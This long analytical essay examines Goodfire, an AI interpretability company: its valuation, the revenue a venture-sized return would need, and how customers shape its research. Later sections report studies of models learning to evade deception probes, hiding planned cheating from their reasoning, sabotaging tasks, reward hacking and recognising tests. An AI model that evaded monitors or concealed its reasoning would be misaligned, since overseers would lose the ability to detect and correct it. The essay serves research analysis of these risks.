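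Large drug companies have far more money, and IBM's article argues that they hesitate to bet millions on a molecule when they can't see why a model chose it. But they test a molecule in cells, animals and people whether or not anyone can explain the model's choice. In July 2026, Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page named Mayo, Prima Mente and Arc but no drug company. No 2026 agreement between a drug company and an interpretability company is publicly known, though there may be a confidential one.

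Drug companies are spending on AI meant to speed up the whole research process. Jensen (2026) reports in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* that Novo Nordisk turned to Anthropic's Claude Science in September 2026. An interpretability company has to persuade the same buyers to pay separately for interpreting their models. That would be much easier with a biomarker or drug target that an independent laboratory had confirmed, which Goodfire doesn't have yet.

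## How much revenue a venture-sized return would require

Even if an independent laboratory confirmed Goodfire's biomarker and drug companies began to pay, investors would earn a venture-sized return only if sales made their shares worth far more than they cost. Those who bought at the $1.25 billion valuation would need much larger sales than earlier investors.

### From a share price to a sales target

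An investor who puts in an amount *I* at a post-money valuation *P* owns *I*/*P* of the company. Later rounds create new shares, which shrink that stake by a proportion *d* (investors call this dilution). If the company ends up worth *E*, the stake is worth (*I*/*P*) × (1 − *d*) × *E*. For the investor to make *M* times the original money,

*E* = *M* × *P* ÷ (1 − *d*)

The amount invested cancels out of the calculation, so the value Goodfire must reach depends on the post-money valuation, the return investors want and later dilution. If the Series B's $1.25 billion valuation includes the new money, which Goodfire hasn't confirmed, and later rounds dilute the investors by 30 per cent, the company would have to be worth $17.9 billion for them to make ten times their money. With no later rounds, it would have to be worth $12.5 billion. If the $1.25 billion excludes the new money, the post-money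 valuation is $1.4 billion and the target rises to $20 billion with the same 30 per cent dilution.

A tenfold return is a demanding target for a Series B investment. Over eight years it works out to 33 per cent a year, compared with 22 per cent for a fivefold return. Series B funds expect fewer failures than seed funds do and might accept fivefold, which would halve the revenue required.

The earlier investors paid much less. Contrary Research puts the Series A at a $200 million valuation. If that is post-money, the $50 million bought 25 per cent, and the Series B diluted it to 22 per cent. Goodfire hasn't published a valuation for its seed round, so assume that the $7 million bought 20 per cent, which the next two rounds cut to 13.2 per cent. (These figures ignore new shares for employees, which would lower them a little.)

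The table assumes 30 per cent further dilution and a company worth 10 to 20 times its annual revenue.

| Round | Stake after the Series B | Paper gain at $1.25 billion | Company value needed for tenfold | Annual revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 13.2% | 24 times | $0.76 billion | $38–76 million |
| Series A | 22% | 5.5 times | $3.2 billion | $162–325 million |
| Series B | 12% | none | $17.9 billion | $0.9–1.8 billion |

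The seed investors could make ten times their money even if Goodfire's value fell by more than a third from today's level. Lightspeed and Menlo invested in all three rounds, so they could do well overall from a sale that earned nothing for DFJ Growth, which joined in the Series B.

Repaying a whole fund is harder still. B Capital manages more than $9 billion across funds for different stages, according to Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026). If it put $75 million into the Series B from a $1 billion fund, it would own 6 per cent of Goodfire, or 4.2 per cent after dilution. Goodfire would have to be worth almost $24 billion for that stake to repay the fund.

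### Whether 10 to 20 times revenue is realistic

Investors have recently paid more than that for some AI companies. Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* reported in 2026 that three companies that host AI models were seeking or discussing new funding, Together AI at a valuation of $7.5 billion, Baseten at $11 billion and Fireworks AI at $15 billion. Menlo's Deedy Das said many companies of this kind were multiplying their revenue from a base of more than $100 million. The three companies' exact revenues aren't public, but if each had $500 million a year, the valuations would be 15, 22 and 30 times revenue, and at $200 million they would be about 38, 55 and 75 times.

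Profit margins should matter to anyone valuing Goodfire, but one sceptical investor complained to Newcomer that funds were applying a multiple to revenue and "assuming the margin doesn't matter". Focused Chaos' *How I'm Pricing an AI Product* cites an estimate by the venture firm Bessemer that AI companies keep 50 to 60 per cent of revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, compared with 80 to 90 per cent for traditional software. If investors pay the same for each dollar kept, a company that keeps 55 per cent is worth about 6.5 times revenue when one that keeps 85 per cent is worth 10 times. Goodfire would then need $2.8 billion in annual revenue to be worth $17.9 billion. If most of its revenue came from researchers' time and investors valued it like a consultancy, at perhaps 3 times revenue, it would need about $6 billion a year.

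High revenue multiples go mainly to companies that are growing fast. If Goodfire reached $1 billion in sales, it would probably be growing more slowly than it is now, so 20 times revenue is a generous assumption for its valuation when its investors sell.

A company's reported revenue can depend on whether it counts the share of sales that its partners keep. Newcomer's *Competing ARR Estimates & Fuzzy Valuation Math in the Spotlight* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion or about $50 billion, depending on whether that share was included. Goodfire could face the same question with the monitors it sells through Baseten. If a customer pays $100 and Baseten keeps $30, Goodfire might report $100 or $70. An investor who applies a multiple of 20 to $100 when $70 is the right figure overvalues the sale by $600.

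### How many customers that takes

Annual sales of $100 million would be enough for the seed investors but are only about a ninth of the lower Series B target.

Press reports put the monitor for AI agents at $185 per million exchanges. If customers paid that and Goodfire kept all of it, $100 million in annual revenue would take 540 billion exchanges a year, or about 1.5 billion a day. At the other reported figure, $51 for 1,500 sessions, it would take 2.9 billion sessions a year, or 8 million a day.

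Both figures may be costs rather than prices. In Focused Chaos' scheme, the seller's cost sets the lowest price it can charge, and the value to the customer sets the highest. For the monitor, the highest price is probably close to the cost of the LLM judge it replaces, which was about 15.5 cents per session. At that price, 1.8 million sessions a day would bring in enough revenue, but customers would save nothing and would need another reason to switch, such as catching cheating that the judge misses.

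The software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves, so $100 million in revenue requires about 101 million resolved conversations. Customers are paying for a finished job that an employee would otherwise have to do. Few customers will pay as much for a monitor, which only checks the work.

Ember would have needed similarly large volumes. At $1.90 per million tokens, earning $100 million a year would take about 53 trillion tokens, as much as 2,000 organisations would use if they ran at the published limit day and night. Ember could in principle have grown to that volume quickly, since its traffic was nearly tripling each month in August 2025. If it had been earning $10,000 a month then, six more triplings would have taken it past $7 million a month by February 2026. But Goodfire had moved on from Ember by then, so the growth probably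 didn't last.

Goodfire would need far fewer customers if each signed a large contract:

| Annual revenue | Contracts of $1 million | Contracts of $5 million | Contracts of $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Tenfold for the seed round | 38–76 | 8–15 | 2–4 |
| Tenfold for the Series A | 162–325 | 32–65 | 8–16 |
| Tenfold for the Series B | 893–1,786 | 179–357 | 45–89 |

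The 893 contracts at $1 million each would require almost 1,800 researchers if each contract occupied two, about twelve times as many people as Eric Ho thought were working full-time in the whole field in 2025. If Silico's agents let one researcher look after ten contracts, about 90 would be enough. The $20 million contracts would have too few customers, because only six companies signed the White House accord and few others have a comparable reason to spend that much.

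A real company would have a mix of customers. The next table adds up the revenue from a fairly optimistic mix, in which one company wins every customer listed.

| Customers | Assumption | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 4 at $20 million | $80 million |
| Other companies that train models | 100 at $1 million | $100 million |
| Drug companies and other users of scientific models | 20 at $5 million | $100 million |
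| Users of agent monitors | 540 billion exchanges at $185 per million | $100 million |
| Banks | 100 at $300,000 | $30 million |
| Auditors of frontier models | 6 at $2 million | $12 million |
| **Total** | | **$422 million** |

At 10 to 20 times revenue, this company would be worth $4.2 billion to $8.4 billion. After 30 per cent further dilution, the Series A investors would have 13 to 26 times their money, an excellent result. The Series B investors would have 2.4 to 4.7 times theirs. For a tenfold return, they would need revenue to double at the higher multiple or quadruple at the lower one.

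A frontier developer could change this result by spending billions rather than millions. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, went public in 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth $95 billion. Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* reports that one early backer, Foundation Capital, had invested $36.8 million and held shares worth 129 times as much. OpenAI had agreed to buy billions of dollars of computing capacity from Cerebras over the next few years. But a developer needs more chips whenever its users send more messages, while it can run one good probe on every message for very little money.

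Goodfire could also sell models. In its Series B announcement, it invited organisations interested in "custom, interpretable, frontier models" to get in touch. A company that supplies the model can charge for everything the customer does with it, so this might be Goodfire's most plausible route to a billion dollars in sales. But it would have to pay for training those models and compete with the companies it hopes to serve.

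### What Goodfire earns now, and what its valuation shows

Goodfire did not disclose its revenue in its funding announcements, and no reliable estimate is public. Contrary Research's survey of the field doesn't give revenue for Tilde, Reticular or Wisent either.

Goodfire reportedly has seven-figure contracts. If it had ten, averaging $2 million a year, its revenue would be $20 million and February's valuation would be about 62 times that. To reach the Series B targets in eight years, revenue would have to grow by 61 to 75 per cent every year. Some software companies have grown that fast, but very few have done so for eight years.

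Investors can rationally pay such a price even if the company has few customers and they don't think it is likely to succeed. A bet that returns either ten times the money or nothing breaks even if it succeeds one time in ten, which requires each of the six claims in the investors' case to have about a 68 per cent chance of being true. To earn an average of 15 per cent a year over eight years, the bet would have to succeed 31 per cent of the time, which requires about an 82 per cent chance for each claim. The possibility of a smaller success, such as a sale for $5 billion, makes the bet more attractive than this.

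The valuation is therefore evidence that some well-informed investors took the possibility of a very large outcome seriously, but it is weak evidence of current demand. The investors bought only about 12 per cent of the company, and the $1.25 billion comes from applying the price of those shares to all the others. Newcomer also reports that startups increasingly sell shares at several valuations in the same deal, so the published valuation can be higher than the average at which investors bought, though nobody has reported that Goodfire did this.

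Part of Goodfire's price may reflect the market for AI researchers in general. In its press release, Goodfire placed itself among the "neolabs", young companies that pursue research the largest developers have neglected. Investors have been generous to such companies. Recursive Superintelligence, for example, launched publicly in 2026 with $650 million. An investor who wanted a stake in a strong research team might have bought Goodfire shares without a clear idea of who would pay for interpretability.

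If Goodfire spends $50 million a year more than it earns, the $150 million gives it three years to find out whether it can reach the revenue a venture-sized return would require.

### What buyers have paid for similar companies

Most successful startups are sold to a larger company rather than listed on a stock exchange. The closest comparisons to an interpretability company are companies that help customers test, monitor or protect AI models. CoreWeave reportedly paid about $1.7 billion for Weights & Biases. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks reportedly paid about $650 million for Protect AI, which scans models and AI applications for security flaws. Check Point reportedly paid about $300 million for Lakera, whose software blocks attacks on language models, and F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI, which sells similar protection. OpenAI and Snowflake didn't disclose what they paid for the testing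 companies Promptfoo and TruEra.

Investors usually hold preferred shares. In a sale, these let them either take back their original money before the founders and employees get anything, or convert to ordinary shares and take a part of the price proportional to their stake. Goodfire's terms aren't public, so the table assumes this standard arrangement, with all three rounds ranking equally. It shows what multiple of their money the investors would get back if Goodfire sold today for the same prices.

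| Sale price | Comparable | Seed | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180 million | CalypsoAI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $300 million | Lakera | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| $650 million | Protect AI | 11 | 2.5 | 1 |
| $1.7 billion | Weights & Biases | 32 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| $5 billion | OpenAI's reported proposal for Goodfire | 94 | 22 | 4 |

The Series B investors would get back exactly what they invested if the company sold for anything from $207 million to $1.25 billion. In a $100 million sale they would lose only about half their money, even though the valuation would have fallen by about nine-tenths. This protection makes it less risky for them to invest at a high valuation, which is another reason not to read the valuation as a revenue forecast.

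At the prices buyers paid for the three security companies, only a seed investor could have made a venture-sized return, and only at Protect AI's price. At the price of Weights & Biases, Series A investors could have made one too. Salesforce recently bought Fin for $3.6 billion, according to Focused Chaos, but even that price would give Goodfire's Series B investors less than three times their money. The reported OpenAI proposal is the only price in the table that would clearly give them a venture-sized return, and it doesn't seem to have depended on Goodfire's revenue.

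### When the buyer wants the staff

A company valued at 10 to 20 times its revenue needs sales of $250 million to $500 million to sell for $5 billion. A frontier developer could also justify that price by the losses the company's researchers might prevent. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion on the lower of the two measures, so a safety problem that Goodfire's researchers could prevent would cost OpenAI $5 billion if it reduced a year's sales by 10 per cent. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its managers reasoned this way, but on this reasoning Goodfire's revenue from its own customers would hardly matter.

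The researchers would matter a great deal to a buyer, which can reduce what the investors receive. A buyer who wants the researchers to stay will usually reserve some of the price for them, often as shares they receive over several years. If OpenAI had set aside $2 billion of a $5 billion price for this, the shareholders would have divided $3 billion, and the Series B investors would have made 2.4 times their money instead of 4 times.

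The buyer might also hire the researchers without buying the company. Contrary Research warned in 2025 that large technology companies were taking staff from AI startups this way, sometimes through unusual deals. In a reverse acquihire, the buyer hires the most important people and pays to license the startup's technology, and the startup's investors may get a good part of that payment. Newcomer reports that a lawsuit over a deal between Nvidia and the chip company Groq could make this strategy harder. If five Goodfire researchers instead resigned and joined OpenAI for $100 million each, Goodfire's investors would get none of the $500 million.

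Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent. If investors want a return of 25 per cent a year, $5 billion now is equivalent to $15.3 billion in five years. If the company is as likely to fail as to succeed, it would have to be worth $30.5 billion in the event of success, with annual revenue of $1.5 billion to $3 billion.

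## How buyers' demands change what is researched

A company that needs more than a billion dollars a year in sales has a strong reason to study whatever customers will pay for. Goodfire also has a purpose that no customer pays for directly. In its seed announcement, it described itself as "dedicated to advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems" and hoped to reduce catastrophic risks. Much of its research serves both its customers and this purpose, but research with no customer may get too little money, or a product may make models harder to check.

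### What buyers can check

Customers mostly pay for results they can check. For example, a shop can count the phone numbers its filter missed, and a drug company can test a biomarker on new blood samples.

| Buyer | What it rewards | How it checks | What it has little reason to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts and users of AI agents | Cheap detection of known problems | Compares cost and errors with an LLM judge | A search for problems nobody has named |
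| Companies that train models | Better performance | Benchmarks, complaints and training bills | A full explanation of why a repair worked |
| Users of scientific models | Discoveries they can use | Laboratory tests | An account of the rest of the model |
| Regulated companies | Documents that satisfy an examiner | The examiner accepts them | Anything the examiner doesn't ask for |

Safety researchers need much of what is in the last column. Suppose a model has learned to give slightly worse advice to people who work for a rival of its developer. Researchers can't train a probe for a problem nobody has thought of, so someone has to look without knowing what they will find.

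Auditing a model for sabotage is slow. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* summarises a study in which audits caught models that sabotaged tasks openly, but automated agents missed subtler sabotage, so people had to read the transcripts. A customer who pays for such an audit will usually be told that it found nothing, and can't easily tell whether the model is clean or the audit was poor.

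Safety researchers also need to know what a method misses. If a detector catches all of 300 known cases, its true miss rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only if future cases resemble those 300. The test puts no upper limit on the miss rate for a kind of deception that nobody has seen. Neel Nanda makes a similar objection to Cammarata's essay. The shop can accept this limitation because it knows what phone numbers look like.

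### What Goodfire has published

Goodfire's research page lists 35 separate works between September 2024 and June 2026, counting one paper and its summary together. Sorted by main subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Sept–Dec 2024 | 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature maps and steering tools | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| How networks represent and compute things | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| Monitoring and testing models | 0 | 2 | 4 |
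| Training and training data | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Scientific models | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **2** | **16** | **17** |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, a 2026 paper on steering is in the second row because it is mainly about the shapes that concepts form in a model and Goodfire labels it "fundamental". By Goodfire's own labels, "applied" work rose from 5 of 16 publications in 2025 to 8 of 17 in the first half of 2026.

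Goodfire's mix of research topics partly followed its products. Both of its works from 2024 were about the kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Ember ran on, and the second came out the day Ember launched. Goodfire published its first study on tracing bad behaviour to training data on April 29, 2026, the day before it launched Silico, which customers use for this kind of tracing. Its research on detecting reward hacking came out a month before it began selling monitors through Baseten.

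But timing alone doesn't prove that customers caused any of this. The research must have started months before it was published, and the idea for the product may have come from a good result. Goodfire had also announced some of its topics in advance. According to Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*, the company planned in April 2025 to release work on language models, image processing and scientific models. It later published on all three.

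The numbers of papers are also small. The share of work on how networks represent and compute things fell from 69 to 41 per cent, but moving three of the 2026 papers into that row would close almost two-thirds of the gap. Later in 2026 Goodfire published Cammarata's essay and its technical companion, which also belong in that row.

### Research without an obvious buyer

*Parameter decomposition* is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation. An SAE splits up a model's activations, while parameter decomposition splits up the parameters themselves. Researchers write a layer's table of parameters, *W*, as a sum of pieces:

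*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

The pieces are trained so that, for any one input, most of them can be removed and the output stays nearly the same. The pieces that remain should be the machinery the model used for that input.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that splitting a model's parameters into pieces assumes less about the model than other methods do. Every combination of the pieces is a set of parameters the original model could have had, so the analysis stays within its architecture. The researchers also hope to avoid *feature splitting*, in which a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides one feature into several. If one SAE finds a "phone number" feature and a larger one finds separate features for mobiles and landlines, it is hard to tell which the model uses.

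No customer is known to have asked for Goodfire's research on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts. Lee Sharkey and several colleagues started this work at Apollo Research before they joined Goodfire, so they seem to have brought the topic with them. It may become useful to customers later. Goodfire's Dan Balsam told Cognitive Revolution that his colleagues had combined the method with targeted training to make a language model forget German but keep its Dutch. A developer might want to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses with the same precision.

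Balsam also said that the "vast majority" of Goodfire's research effort goes into better ways of dividing models into parts, and only a small amount into steering their training, though he expects that amount to grow. His estimate is an executive's, but it is consistent with the publication list.

Other papers address the safety problem of finding faults that nobody has specified. In August 2025 Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath published a method called *model diff amplification*. A language model gives every possible next token a score, *z*. The method compares the scores before and after a round of training and exaggerates the difference:

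*z* = *z*ₐfter + α(*z*ₐfter − *z*before)

A large α makes a habit that training made slightly more likely common enough to notice, even if nobody knew to look for it. This could save a great deal of testing. Testers need about 300,000 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that appears in one reply in 100,000. In May 2026 Aranguri and a colleague claimed to predict rare failures with a thirtieth as many replies, or about 10,000 here. Goodfire also published two studies on models that recognise they are being tested, a subject that matters more to safety evaluators than to a shop.

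Fundamental and commercial research overlap. Many models arrange the days of the week in a circle. McGrath pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution that an engineer who wants to change how a model handles dates would gain little by adjusting only "Monday". Steering in a straight line from Monday to Friday also passes through the middle of the circle, which represents no day. Balsam thinks this is why users of Ember, Goodfire's first product, got gibberish when they steered too hard. So Goodfire's papers on the geometry of concepts, which look like pure science, could fix a fault in Ember.

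Customers may influence research most by keeping some projects from being started, and those projects don't appear in any list of publications. McGrath said in March 2026 that Goodfire was holding back some work on training for both safety and commercial reasons, and that he found this uncomfortable as a scientist. Later that year, Balsam said the company had published nearly all its research.

### Intentional design

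The sharpest dispute about Goodfire's research is over *intentional design*, its plan to use interpretability to guide what a model learns. McGrath set out the plan in a Goodfire essay in February 2026.

McGrath thinks AI training is mostly what engineers call *open-loop*, like a heater on a timer that runs for the same time however warm the room is. Developers choose the data, train the model, test it, change the data and try again. He wants training to be *closed-loop*, like a thermostat that measures the temperature and adjusts the heating. Developers would see what the model is learning at each step and correct it while training continues.

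Suppose a shop trains its chatbot on conversations handled by its best employee, who solved problems quickly but offered a discount to anyone who complained. Ordinary training teaches the chatbot both habits, and the shop might not find out until profits fall.

Intentional design starts by splitting the training signal into parts that people can name. At each token *t*, training produces a gradient *g*ₜ, which shows how changing the activations there would affect the model's error. If *d* is a feature's direction and *f*ₜ is how active the feature is, the team calculates

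average over all tokens of *f*ₜ × (*g*ₜ · *d*)

A result far from zero means the example would change the model's use of that feature a lot. The list for one conversation might include "explains a delay" and "offers a discount". McGrath's own example also included a feature for phrases beginning with "So", which was unrelated to what he wanted to teach.

Nobody could read such a list for millions of examples, so McGrath would have a language model choose which parts to apply, using written principles. The shop could say in plain English that the chatbot should stop offering discounts, and the language model would reject that part of the lesson each time. Such an instruction contains far more information than the single score a model usually gets in reinforcement learning.

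This choice is hard to carry out because deleting the unwanted part of the gradient fails, as it did in McGrath's pirate example. He calls this approach "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients. Better techniques change what training gives the model an incentive to learn.

One method he admires is *inoculation prompting*. If a model is repeatedly rewarded for cheating on a task it was told to do honestly, it may learn to ignore instructions in general. If the instructions say that cheating is allowed this time, training is less likely to change the model's general behaviour. But researchers have to predict the cheating, so the method is still open-loop.

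Goodfire's techniques could handle only fairly simple behaviours in early 2026. A feature's meaning can also drift as training changes the model, which would make its label wrong. The shop could instead remove the discounts from its training data. In its own study of data debugging, Goodfire found that filtering out examples and changing the rewards had roughly the same effects, including about as much unintended damage. McGrath's approach will be worth more when nobody can spot the unwanted lesson by reading the data.

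Using interpretability tools to guide training appeals to a company with customers, because the customers can see whether the trained model behaves better. McGrath thinks this is good for the science too, because interpretability researchers have struggled to measure their progress. He proposes measuring it by whether their tools make training produce the desired result.

### When training teaches a model to pass the test

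Critics object that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade the detector instead of changing its behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on such signals "the most forbidden technique", because it can destroy the tool people would need to discover that the training had gone wrong.

Training models against a deception detector could make its results much less informative. Suppose one model in five is deceptive, and the detector flags 90 per cent of deceptive models and 5 per cent of honest ones. A model that passes then has only about a 2.6 per cent chance of being deceptive. If training teaches deceptive models to avoid the detector, so that it flags only 10 per cent of them, that chance rises to about 19 per cent, close to the 20 per cent before the test. The developer would see more models pass and might think the training had worked.

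Training a model against a probe will almost certainly teach it to evade the probe if developers use the crudest method, which is to penalise a high probe score, *w*·*x* + *b*, and pass the penalty back through the probe. Training then moves the activations *x* in the direction −*w*, which lowers the score even if the model keeps writing the same false statements. McGrath called this method "absolutely the dumbest thing you could possibly do" on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

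Goodfire's first reply is that its method works differently. In the hallucination experiment, the probe read only a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained received a score and no information about *w*. It couldn't evade the probe by rearranging its own activations, only by writing text that the frozen copy misread.

A model trained against a frozen copy of itself might still learn to mislead the copy. If the copy can usually detect when a shop's chatbot has invented a delivery date, the chatbot could learn to stop inventing dates. It could also learn to say that the courier had confirmed the date by email, if that made the copy less likely to flag the date. Mowshowitz makes this objection in *AI 177 Part 2 Wish You Were Here*, where he discusses a later Goodfire experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The experiment based the reward on J-space, a part of a model's activations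 that seems to matter for long-range planning. Mowshowitz accepts that using a frozen copy is better than a cruder method, but he expects a model to learn to mislead the copy if training pushes hard enough. He suspects that this experiment didn't push very hard.

The critics also object to splitting the gradient. An SAE never accounts for everything in a model, so part of each gradient remains unlabelled. If the language model rejects every part labelled "deception", any deceptive habit that survives is likely to be in the unlabelled part.

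### What the experiments have found

The best-known warning is a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's researchers penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. Cheating fell at first but came back with more training, and the model no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. Luke Bailey, Erik Jenner and colleagues had already shown that models can learn to evade many kinds of detectors that read activations.

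FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published a more detailed study of the question within days of Goodfire's hallucination work in February 2026. According to McGrath, its researchers found that passing the penalty back through the probe failed immediately, and that a poor probe put much less pressure on the model to change its behaviour. Balsam acknowledged that several of their other arrangements also trained models to evade the probe.

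Goodfire's results are more encouraging. Its researchers never saw the model fool the probe in the hallucination experiment, and Balsam says his team has since used similar rewards on models with up to a trillion parameters. For the Qwen experiment, Mowshowitz reports two figures from Goodfire, a 37 per cent reduction in hallucinations in one account and 58 per cent in another. Together, the experiments suggest that whether a model learns to evade a probe depends heavily on how researchers set up the training.

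Hallucinations are also one of the easier cases. Goodfire's researchers could check the probe by having another model look up the facts on the web. The trained model could have evaded this check only by predicting what the search would find. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a model is being deceptive, so the method has succeeded on the kind of problem where failure would be easiest to notice.

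Goodfire accepts this limit. Balsam said in March that he wouldn't recommend using the method to make a model less deceptive, and that perhaps it should never be allowed for some uses. McGrath said researchers shouldn't use it on a frontier model at the current level of understanding. He would first want serious *auditing games*, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it, to confirm that the training hadn't made faults harder to detect.

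McGrath's second reply to the critics is that developers could keep some detectors out of training and use them only for the final test. Detectors used in training have to use little compute because they run constantly, and SAEs would suit that job. The final test happens far less often, so developers could use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend days investigating a model. But the most successful tools so far rely on similar assumptions about how models store concepts, and McGrath admits that this limits how independent the final test can be. Training that leads a model to evade one tool might lead it to evade the others too.

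The final test would also become less reliable if developers kept using it. Suppose a deceptive model has a 10 per cent chance of passing. If a developer retrains after each failure and tries ten times, the chance that at least one deceptive version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, even if the developer never trains a version against the test. A developer with a release date to meet would be tempted to keep trying. This is why it matters that McGrath refuses to endorse the method in a risky frontier run until the held-out problem is solved.

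Balsam's best argument for continuing the research is that developers have to shape training somehow, and nobody has shown how to align models without doing so. If future models keep learning after release, monitoring a fixed model won't be enough. He also points out that Goodfire sells monitors, so making models impossible to monitor would ruin one of its own products. That gives Goodfire a commercial reason to be careful, though customers would punish it only for failures they noticed.

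### Who could hold Goodfire to its promises

As a public benefit corporation, Goodfire can give up some profit for its mission, but few people could force it to. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups incorporate, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of a private company can sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit. At Goodfire those shareholders are mainly the founders and investors. Goodfire's stated purpose is also so broad that a filter for Rakuten, a test for Alzheimer's and a study of parameters could all count as advancing it.

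Goodfire published a safety policy by McGrath on December 23, 2024, the day Ember launched. That was more than a year before his essay on intentional design, so his and Balsam's statements since then are a better guide to the company's position on training. These are promises by executives, and later management could drop them.

Balsam said customers who want to use Silico's agents for cybersecurity research have to speak to Goodfire first. He would let a customer remove the refusals from a model with 8 billion parameters, because such a model could do little harm, but not from an agent with several trillion parameters. Goodfire gives grants to safety researchers who want to use Silico, which funds some research that customers might not pay for.

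Current and former Goodfire employees could warn outsiders if the company broke its promises. Liv Gorton, who helped launch Ember and was the first-named researcher on the Evo 2 work, has left the company. Her departure alone is not evidence either way about whether Goodfire's training research is safe.

Past non-disparagement agreements, which forbid employees to criticise their company, may have made such warnings less likely. In the online discussion where McGrath called frontier developers "terrible customers", a commenter criticised Goodfire for asking employees to sign these agreements and for keeping some of them secret. McGrath called the criticism "fair" and said the agreements were no longer part of Goodfire's default paperwork. He declined to discuss details and accepted that this would make it harder for the commenter to trust the company. It is unclear whether Goodfire released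 people who had already signed, so outsiders can't assume that former employees' silence means approval.

### Useful tasks without customers

Researchers can move towards practical work even when they have nothing to sell. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to what it called *pragmatic interpretability*. Under this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that can stand in for it, and try the simplest method first. One of the team's examples of such work was Anthropic's test of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

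The team's reasons were much like McGrath's for wanting a measure of success, since researchers who never test their explanations on a real task can fool themselves for years. Goodfire might therefore have shifted toward applied work even without investors, because the field had become impatient with methods that produced little beyond interesting pictures.

DeepMind faces some commercial pressure, since Google uses probes in Gemini, but Nanda's team doesn't have to find a buyer for each project. The team can pick a task because the task resembles a future danger, while Goodfire has to fund such work with investors' money or profits from something else. Both groups could build probes but test them on different problems.

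Non-profits are freer to choose questions that no buyer will pay to answer, although they have to persuade donors. The Alignment Research Center, for example, has studied how to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in testing, which is close to asking what a method misses. FAR.AI could publish the ways training against probes goes wrong without harming a product of its own.

Companies also benefit from this work. Transluce, another non-profit, collected questions to which language models reliably give strange answers. One is whether someone who has had four drinks should drive everyone home because the others have had eight, and models consistently say yes. According to Balsam, a Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to a single neuron that responded to the number of drinks, but too weakly. Strengthening it corrected the answer without any side effects that the researcher could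 find.
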